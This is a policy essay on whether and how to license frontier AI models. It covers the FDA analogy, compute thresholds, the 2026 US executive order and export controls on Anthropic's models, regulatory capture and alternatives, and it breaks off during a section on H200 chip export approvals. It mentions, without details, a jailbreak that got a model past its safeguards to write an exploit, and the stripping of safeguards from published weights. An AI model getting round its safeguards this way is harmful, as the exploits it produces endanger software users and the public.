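In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government was considering a process in which developers would release future AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The comparison is attractive because the FDA keeps products off the market until companies produce evidence, but AI developers cannot easily produce the same kind of evidence.

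A company testing a drug for high blood pressure names an endpoint before the trial starts, such as the average fall in pressure after twelve weeks. It gives the drug to a random half of the patients and a placebo to the others. If the difference between the groups is too large to be chance, the drug works for people like those in the trial, and officials can weigh that benefit against the side effects. The drug stays the same after approval, and future patients will resemble the ones in the trial.

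Trials also limit how common an unseen side effect is likely to be. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, officials can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000. If testers send a model 3,000 random requests for help with a crime and it refuses them all, the same calculation gives the same limit, but the result is much less reassuring. If one request in 1,000 succeeds, and each attempt is independent, a criminal who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also choose their requests carefully rather than at random. A single success may harm thousands of people, whereas a side effect harms only the patient who has it.

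Carpenter and Ezell gave further reasons for a poor fit. The product is hard to define because developers and their customers keep changing it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, which may also spread well beyond the person using the model. Several companies may share responsibility for the same system.

The available substitutes are tests of dangerous abilities, attacks by outside experts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system will not cause a particular harm. ControlAI would ban the development of any system without a safety case. Nuclear regulators work in a similar way because they cannot melt down reactors as a trial, but they rely on engineers who can calculate how pumps and valves fail. Smith pointed out that researchers do not understand the internal workings of large models, and in 2024 he said the science of testing them was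 in its infancy.

A comparison with existing models may be the nearest practical equivalent to an endpoint. Researchers often test a new drug against the standard treatment, and an official could likewise ask how much a new model adds to what criminals can already get. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes something like this for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. It would score each one by four criteria:

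- How far it takes the user beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack it makes possible.
- How little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
- How easily other people could find it.

Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, several of which would need licences themselves, so a regulator would want its own experts to check the scoring. Judging new models by comparison also allows risk to build up gradually. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but every approval raises the baseline for the next one. After ten such approvals, a regulator could accept a model that it would have refused at the start.

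### Why training compute is only a first filter

Even if tests are what matter, a FLOP threshold is useful in the law because the planned amount of compute is one of the few facts about a model that anyone can check before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous. They said that regulators should refine the scope later, because good data and new algorithms also make models more capable.

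FLOP can be a misleading measure of danger, because many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP will be harmless and some systems trained with far less are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who asked a specialised drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought that other laws should deal with such narrow systems.

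Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a threshold based on the compute used to train it cannot distinguish between them. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group working on cyber defence.

Developers also use more and more compute after the main training run. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on initial training and another 4 × 10^24 teaching the model to solve problems by trial and error. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is over ControlAI's threshold, but neither stage is over it alone. A regulator can fix that by adding the stages together. Compute spent when the model is in use is harder to account for. A model that makes a hundred attempts at a problem and keeps the best one may beat a larger model that tries once, and a regulator could not tell that from the training records.

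Models derived from other models cause similar trouble. Someone who downloads published weights could remove the safeguards with perhaps 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. If the law counts the original developer's compute too, thousands of small companies and hobbyists may need licences. If it doesn't, they can all start from a powerful model and stay far below the threshold. ControlAI proposes handling this through the application licence, with automatic approval for changes that add no significant capability, but somebody has to test each new version to find out whether it qualifies.

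A developer can also copy a large model's abilities without its weights, by sending it many questions and training a smaller model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The smaller model's own FLOP count is then a poor measure of its abilities.

A threshold is therefore most useful for deciding who must notify the regulator and run tests, but the regulator should not grant or refuse a licence based on the threshold alone.

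### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the United States chose to test models by capability instead of FLOP, and made the tests voluntary. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. President Trump was due to sign an order in May, but the White House dropped the plan over concerns about innovation. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and that the order Trump later signed allows 30.

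Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it gave officials from the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

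1. ask whether a model it is still developing is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, so the public may wait considerably longer. In section 3(c), Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, who advised him on AI, stressed the same point in response to fears of an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, observed that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorizing it.

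Another analysis at Just Security argued that the order nevertheless creates what a mandatory scheme would need most, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is a fair point, but the test covers only cyber abilities, and because it requires an existing model, officials cannot use it to decide in advance which training runs to examine.

Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* why a voluntary scheme of this kind tends to become compulsory in practice. The test is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so a developer that stays out may lose customers to one that takes part. Reddy also considers the opposite possibility, that a developer could decline and bet that the government would do nothing, but events soon made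 that a bad bet.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced controls on model weights and required an export licence for access to two finished models. The main events were:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners.
- 12 June: Commerce orders Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model.
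- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues to overturn the order.
- 26 June: Commerce exempts a list of trusted organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5.
- 30 June: Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restores access to Fable 5.

The order was an "is informed" letter, the same kind of private notice BIS had used to stop sales of the H20. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

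The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says that Fable, when prompted with the technique, identified some software flaws and in one case wrote code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but Commerce has not published its own evidence, so outsiders have little to compare with Anthropic's account.

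The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence by letter if goods or technology may reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

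The second power concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Using a model also may not be an export at all, since a user abroad sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. BIS advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote computing falls outside its rules, which also weakens Commerce's position. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might point to the risk of users training their own models on the answers, but doubts that this would be enough. Since Commerce withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, the court may have no reason to decide.

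According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption of 26 June applied to organisations named in an annex to a second letter and to their foreign employees. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but it did not cover Fable. Anthropic made promises to get the controls lifted entirely. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, to work with the government on standards and releases for Fable, Mythos and "future models", and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them and a share of its compute for research.

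Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the gain in safety is uncertain.

The affair supports part of the case for licensing. The government had no procedure for deciding before release, so it recalled a product three days after launch, when customers had already begun to rely on it. Anthropic itself said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

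But a licence would probably not have prevented this dispute. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. According to Anthropic, all the testers together spent thousands of hours on them. An official would very likely have approved the model based on those tests, and Amazon's report would still have arrived afterwards. A licensing law would therefore need rules for reopening a decision, including how serious a new finding must be and how long a developer has to fix it.

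### Whether the United States now licenses models

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June the company offered the model only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. He also complained publicly about "the government picking the customers".

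*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing without a law, though no single step does. Officials now influence what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. The paper accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. For example, it says a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party.

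*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, agreed with the president's opponents that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a system of compulsory approval in practice.

The Trump administration denies that it dictates access to frontier AI models. A White House official told CNBC that testing is voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An unnamed source in the same report says the government will have to explicitly approve the partners for future limited releases. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

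Lutnick's own words fit this account badly. When he announced the end of the controls on Fable, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). For 18 days in June, Anthropic also faced a formal licence requirement, which was not voluntary in any sense. OpenAI's case is less clear, since it agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor.

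However, the American arrangement lacks most of what Smith and ControlAI proposed. Developers have no published threshold, application procedure or deadline, and no stated way to appeal. The administration finished its framework by early August and showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes, and that five Democratic senators wrote to ask for details. The framework was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (2026) by Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

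The Center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional vote to overrule him. If the courts treat models or their answers as speech, the Constitution may require similar safeguards: clear criteria, a quick decision, access to a judge and a government justification for each refusal. According to Tam's *United States*, bills that would require testing before release had not become law by late November 2026. The state laws that Tam describes, in California, New York and elsewhere, mostly require safety plans, incident reports or audits.

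In early December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). No second export control on a model appears to have become public by then, but this is weak evidence that none had been issued. BIS sends its letters privately, and the June letter became public only when Bloomberg published it.

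## The case against licensing and the alternatives

Critics of AI licensing argue that requiring permission to train or release a model will mostly protect the largest developers, and that officials cannot define safety well enough to grant or refuse a licence on good grounds. They also fear what a government or a handful of companies could do with control over compute. Few of these critics claim that the technology is harmless.

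### Why companies might want to need a licence

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because the state can subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected that any industry with enough political influence would try to control entry. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not let in any new major carriers since 1938.

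Companies can win such favours in a democracy because the gains go to a few and the costs are spread over many. Suppose a licence keeps out a rival that would have saved 100 million AI subscribers $2 a year each. If four existing companies share the $200 million, each gains $50 million a year and can profitably spend much of that on lobbying. Each subscriber loses only $2 a year, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon on the issue.

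Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found that states allowed heavier trucks if they had more trucks on farms, or if their railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Concern for road surfaces alone would not explain either pattern. His results were weaker when he tried to explain which occupations states licensed.

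The theory fits some of the early lobbying on AI. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's chief executive proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023 and that Microsoft wanted licences for large models and the data centres that host them. But a company that sincerely feared its own products would have made the same proposals, so the lobbying is weak evidence of the companies' motives.

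Guha and colleagues also draw on evidence from other licensed fields. They cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations, and a study that put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development, so it doesn't show how much the approval process adds. However, studies of previously unregulated health services found that licensing improved their quality.

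Professions and companies that compete with AI would try to influence the regulator, as AI developers would. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball points out that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies stand to lose business to AI. A central regulator would give them a single office to lobby. They might, for example, ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball worries about this at least as much as about lobbying by technology companies, which he thinks have seldom sought barriers against competitors in recent decades.

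### India's industrial licences and their repeal

A 1951 law required Indian manufacturers to get a licence before opening a large factory, expanding it substantially or adding a new product. Planners set a target capacity for each industry, and officials could refuse applicants once existing licences covered the target, so a large company could block its rivals by applying early, even if it never built the factory. In 1967 R. K. Hazari, an economist who reviewed the system for the Planning Commission, reported that the Birla group, one of India's largest, had filed multiple applications to block rivals in this way. A company like Birla could profit from a licence by leaving it unused, unlike Krueger's importers, who wasted money competing for licences they meant to use.

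A cap on the number of training runs would encourage the same tactic unless unused licences expired. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most would have expired after a year.

India freed about a third of its industries from licensing in 1985 and most of the rest in 1991. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) uses this sequence to compare how the same industry responded in different states, which was possible because the government freed each industry everywhere in India at once. The paper classifies the states' labour law by counting the amendments each state had made, in favour of workers or employers, to a national law on industrial disputes.

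Suppose a newly freed industry grows by 30 per cent in a state whose law favours employers and by 15 per cent in one whose law favours workers. Industries that still need licences grow by 10 per cent in the first state and 5 per cent in the second. The freed industry's extra growth is then 20 percentage points in the first state and 10 in the second. The study measures the gap between those two figures.

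Aghion and colleagues found that after delicensing, industries grew faster in states with pro-employer laws than in those with pro-worker laws. An earlier version of the study (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2005) also covered employment, investment and the entry of new factories, and again found unequal effects. This is probably because a company gains little from permission to expand if it can't easily hire, dismiss or reorganise workers.

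Aditya Bhattacharjea, an economist in Delhi, has disputed the classification of states, objecting that Gujarat, a state popular with investors, counted as pro-worker because of one minor amendment. A gap between states also doesn't measure how much repeal raised output in India as a whole.

The study supports one argument against AI licensing, that a licence can hold back companies that were otherwise ready to grow. By the same logic, abolishing a training licence would do little for a developer that couldn't get chips or electricity. The comparison is weakest on benefits, because repealing a licence for dangerous models might give up a great deal of protection against disasters. India's repeal gave up very little, since its planners had licensed factories to direct investment.

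### What officials would have to define

Guha and colleagues argue that nobody can design the equivalent of a crash test for a general-purpose AI model, because its developer doesn't know everything customers will do with it. A crash test works because officials know roughly how cars crash. The FDA had approved 950 AI-enabled medical devices by August 2024, but its task was easier because each device had a stated medical purpose that officials could test.

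Even so, the FDA has struggled with updates. A system that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients, and its maker may need to retrain it. The agency has therefore begun to let companies describe some future changes in their original applications, so they don't need a new approval for each one. Ball says the leading developers adjust their models almost every week. A licensing law would have to state which of these adjustments create a new model, and Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators know how to make that distinction.

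Officials might also license the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Wikipedia offered similar pointers to someone who wanted to start a pandemic. That comparison is too old to be strong evidence about the models of 2026. Their wider argument holds up better. An attacker would also need a laboratory and materials, and controlling those may do more good. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, recommends international rules requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen each order for dangerous sequences.

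Officials can act before they have a perfect test. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, agree that regulators have limited expertise, but think regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules for them. They recommend that regulators start with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and write more specific rules as they learn. An official can notice that a developer has no plan for a stolen model without knowing the ideal plan. The drawback is that broad principles give officials a lot of discretion, and a developer could lose its licence for not being "safe and secure" without having known what that required.

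### Compute controls and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that licensing would concentrate power instead of containing it. A company that trains a powerful model can adapt it to any purpose, while everyone else gets a restricted version through the company's servers. If the law also stops outsiders from training or publishing models, they can't catch up. Guha and colleagues add that outsiders often find security flaws in open technology, so closing it could make some dangers harder to discover.

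One proposal for controlling compute is to build a mechanism into each chip that reports the chip's location or inspects its computations. A mechanism that could recognise malicious use would spare developers from monitoring their customers. But Ball argues that it would be at least a government-mandated security hole, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. His objection is much stronger against chips that inspect computations than against chips that report only their location.

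He also thinks compute controls tend to spread, because each one gives buyers a reason to smuggle chips or buy them through another country, and officials respond with a wider control. In his account, US policy went from restricting a narrow range of chips for China in 2022 to the worldwide Diffusion Rule in about two years. The government later abandoned that rule, so the process can reverse, although the rule's replacement still applies worldwide.

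Koonin argues that domestic licences would restrain the wrong developers, because a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad and foreign governments would have little reason to restrain their own laboratories. He also says that inspectors could not tell a 70-billion-parameter model being trained on a rented cluster from a weather forecast. That may be true, but training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. The larger runs that most worry supporters of licensing need thousands of chips for months. A laboratory that moved abroad would need chips there too, and the United States already requires licences to export them to many countries.

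### Four alternatives

Critics of licensing have proposed several ways to make developers more careful without requiring permission for each model:

| Alternative | What it needs from the state | What it cannot stop in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on large developers | Access to company accounts, and inspectors who understand how developers work | A dangerous model from a company too small to be covered |
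| Private certification | A commission that can judge the certifiers, and a law that limits liability | Anything done by a developer that stays out |
| Liability | Courts, and clear rules on who pays for misuse | Any release, since it only makes a harmful one expensive |
| Disclosure and audit | An office that reads the reports, standards for auditors, and penalties for lying | A risky release that the developer has described honestly |

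#### Duties on the developer as an organisation

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The paper compares this approach to bank regulation, where a failure in a company's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

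One argument against licensing is that compute is hard to count. A failed run may restart from a saved copy, and it's unclear whether the repeated stretch of training should count twice. A developer may also use a large model to find a better design, then use that design to train a small model that falls below the threshold. Regulators could settle each question, but developers would keep raising new ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

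Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A spy on the staff could sabotage safety systems, or a developer could fail to protect a discovery that would help a foreign government build its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities they find, or appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board. These duties don't depend on deciding when an updated model becomes a new one.

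A company could try to escape the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating companies under common control as one. The spending limit leaves a larger gap. The training run in the earlier licensing example would cost about $54 million in chip rental, so a company that spent little on anything else could do 18 runs of that size in a year and stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

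Regulating companies can also include licensing them. As an example of strict regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear plants, which need operating licences and face constant inspection. A US Senate bill of 2023 would have required licences for AI platforms with enough users and sales. That test might have missed OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, when, as Guha and colleagues point out, the company was relatively obscure. A test based on spending would cover such a company sooner.

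#### Private certifying bodies

In the scheme Ball proposed on his own, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies, or none. Each body would audit its developers once a year and certify those that met its standards. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

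Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could withdraw a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its immunity. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certified careless ones.

The threat would be less convincing if one body certified most of the industry, because the commission would have to strip several major companies of protection at once. Private rating agencies also set a bad precedent before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed while taking fees from the companies that issued those securities. Ball is more concerned about staff with financial ties to developers, and suggests making them sell their shares or limiting how many people a body may hire from the industry. Certifiers would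 still depend on their customers' fees under either measure.

#### Liability

Ball calls liability the present default in the United States. He sees an advantage in liability because courts can adapt the law to harms that have occurred rather than guess at future ones.

But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in such cases, compared with 85 per cent under the US government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. He also expects victims to sue the richest company involved instead of the most careless. For example, if a small start-up built a harmful product on Anthropic's model, victims would probably sue Anthropic.

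He thinks developers generally should not have to pay when customers misuse a model, just as a telephone company doesn't pay when someone commits fraud by phone. The comparison is only partly fair, because AI developers already filter requests and refuse some, while nobody expects a telephone company to listen to calls. The comparison is also harder to apply to published weights, which the developer no longer controls.

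Ball's two positions conflict in practice. His certification scheme attracts developers by offering protection from lawsuits, so they will join only if they fear being sued. A state that wants the scheme to work has to keep the threat of liability strong for developers who stay out.

#### Disclosure and outside audit

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. California's governor requested the report after he vetoed a stricter bill. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who expose wrongdoing and outside researchers who test models.

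California put much of this into a statute that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The risk to their reputation will probably deter these companies more than the fine.

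The 2026 laws of Illinois and California combine disclosure with outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which readers of a published plan can't do. But if the law lets developers write their own plans, an audit may confirm only that a company followed a weak one.

Koonin proposes that developers keep detailed records of tests and incidents, which a designated government body could inspect in confidence. Officials would learn more from these records than from a public report, since a developer won't publish a method of defeating its own safeguards. He admits that such requirements can easily turn into paperwork that makes nobody safer.

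Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on the work of Guha and colleagues, says that many of the problems with licensing also affect registration, disclosure and auditing. An official who lacks the expertise to tell whether a model is safe enough to license will also have trouble telling whether an audit was thorough. But a mistake in reading an audit doesn't hold up a harmless product, as a mistake in licensing can.

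### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Supporters of licensing reply that liability fails in the cases they care about. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), a standard work in the economics of law, compares liability and regulation on four points. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it usually costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when a company can't pay for all the damage it might do or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

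Limited assets also weaken a developer's reason to buy safeguards. The developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion, and its release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A $1 billion safeguard that halved this chance would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage, but it would save the developer only $250 million in expected liability (0.5 per cent of $50 billion), so a company that considered only lawsuits would not buy it.

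Compulsory insurance would give developers a reason to be careful, because insurers would charge careless ones more. But no insurer is likely to cover a $500 billion loss. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required operators of large reactors to carry insurance and has capped their total liability for an accident, but every reactor still needs a licence.

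Shavell's comparison only partly favours licensing, though. His first reason to prefer liability applies to AI, because developers know far more about their models than officials do. He concluded that liability and regulation should often be used together.

### Whether barriers to entry matter with so few developers

In an ordinary trade, entry costs can reduce competition and raise prices. A hairdresser who has to train for a year before earning anything may give up, and customers then pay more for a haircut. At the frontier of AI in the United States, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop its systems. A $20 million licence application would add only 2 per cent to a $1 billion budget. The cost of chips and electricity would keep out far more competitors than the licence would.

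This is a good reply as long as the licence covers only the frontier. Ball estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. A model with a certain dangerous ability that cost $100 million to develop one year might therefore cost only $10 million the next. If the law required a licence for any model with that ability, the same $20 million application would then cost twice as much as the model. A fixed compute threshold would spare the developer of the cheaper model this expense, but only by leaving a model with the same ability unlicensed.

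Stigler's other worry also applies more strongly to a small industry. Five AI companies can agree on what to ask for in a single meeting, and each would keep a large share of whatever they won, whereas thousands of hairdressers have to organise before they can lobby, and each is tempted to leave the work to others.

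## Whether discretion leads to better decisions or to favours

The best test of how US officials use their discretion is a set of export licences for which only Nvidia and AMD applied. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS decided how many Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips could go to China and which Chinese companies could buy them. Billions of dollars depended on these decisions, and the rule left a lot to officials' judgement. A congressional committee later published many of the decisions, so outsiders can compare what officials approved with what the rule required.

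### The conditions for an H200 licence

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the chip-making capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes two more requirements. Exports of each chip to China may not exceed 50 per cent of the number sold for use in the United States, and the exporter must describe any remote users from countries of concern.

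A reviewer can check some of these conditions much better than others:

| Condition | What a reviewer can check | What rests on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in the United States | The laboratory's results | Very little |
| Volume of at most 50 per cent of US sales | Sales records and the total already licensed | That chips sold to US customers stayed in US use |
| No harm to US supply | Order books and delivery dates | That the same factories would not otherwise have made more for US customers |
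| Screening by the buyer | The buyer's written procedures | That the buyer follows them inside China |
| Remote users | The names the buyer supplies | That the list is complete and stays accurate |

The supply condition is hard to check because it concerns what would have happened without the sale. TSMC makes the H200 with the same four-nanometre process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and its chief executive had said that capacity for its advanced processes was about three times short of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of the memory these chips need, had sold its whole output for 2026. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could credibly certify that sales to China would not reduce supply to US customers. An exporter could honestly certify this for chips already in a warehouse, but probably not for hundreds of thousands of new ones.

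The conditions on buyers and remote users depend on Chinese companies reporting facts that their government may want hidden. Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a cloud company that rented H200s to an army contractor would have a strong reason to leave the contractor off the list. CNAS opposes the sales altogether, but this point holds even if one supports them.

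An applicant's own diligence matters more when reviewers have to rely on its word. In December 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and other lawmakers interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said afterwards that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Meeks said that Huang had named Teter as the person responsible and that Teter had denied it. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had similar concerns. Huang said in his prepared testimony to the Senate that Nvidia had a team working to keep its technology from bad actors.

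The volume cap is easier to check but also easier to waive. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy because the administration can change it or approve exports above the threshold. So officials had discretion over the buyers and, if they wanted it, over the total volume of exports.

### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 chips in 21 applications, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May and cited in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

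Four of the buyers attracted the most attention because they are now on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly help the Chinese military. The numbers approved for each company come from Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report how much each one sought and when the Pentagon listed it, and the last row is what remains after subtraction:

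| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Not formally; added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Not formally; added in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Not formally; added in June 2026 |
| All others | About 2.25 million | About 608,000 | Not reported |

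Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips went to companies designated as military, according to Outlook India. He questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review. His percentage is right for the Pentagon's list as it stood in November, since the four recipients on it got 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent. When BIS approved the sales, only Tencent was formally listed, and its share was 17 per cent. But licensing officials had some warning about the other three, because the Pentagon had briefly added them in February before withdrawing the list.

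The Pentagon's list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts and does not forbid exports, so officials could lawfully approve a sale to Tencent. They may have had intelligence that made them comfortable with it. They have not published a reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether they considered the exception carefully.

BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips that companies asked for, which is some evidence that it did not grant every request. But some applications may still have been pending in May, and buyers who expect officials to cut their orders have a reason to ask for too much. Alibaba received 8 per cent of what it asked for, possibly because its request was so large, while Tencent, a listed company, received all of it. James had reported a ceiling of 100,000 chips per buyer. Tencent's total seems to exceed that, but the records don't specify which chips these companies sought,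 and Tencent may have held licences for both designers' products.

### How the approvals compare with the cap

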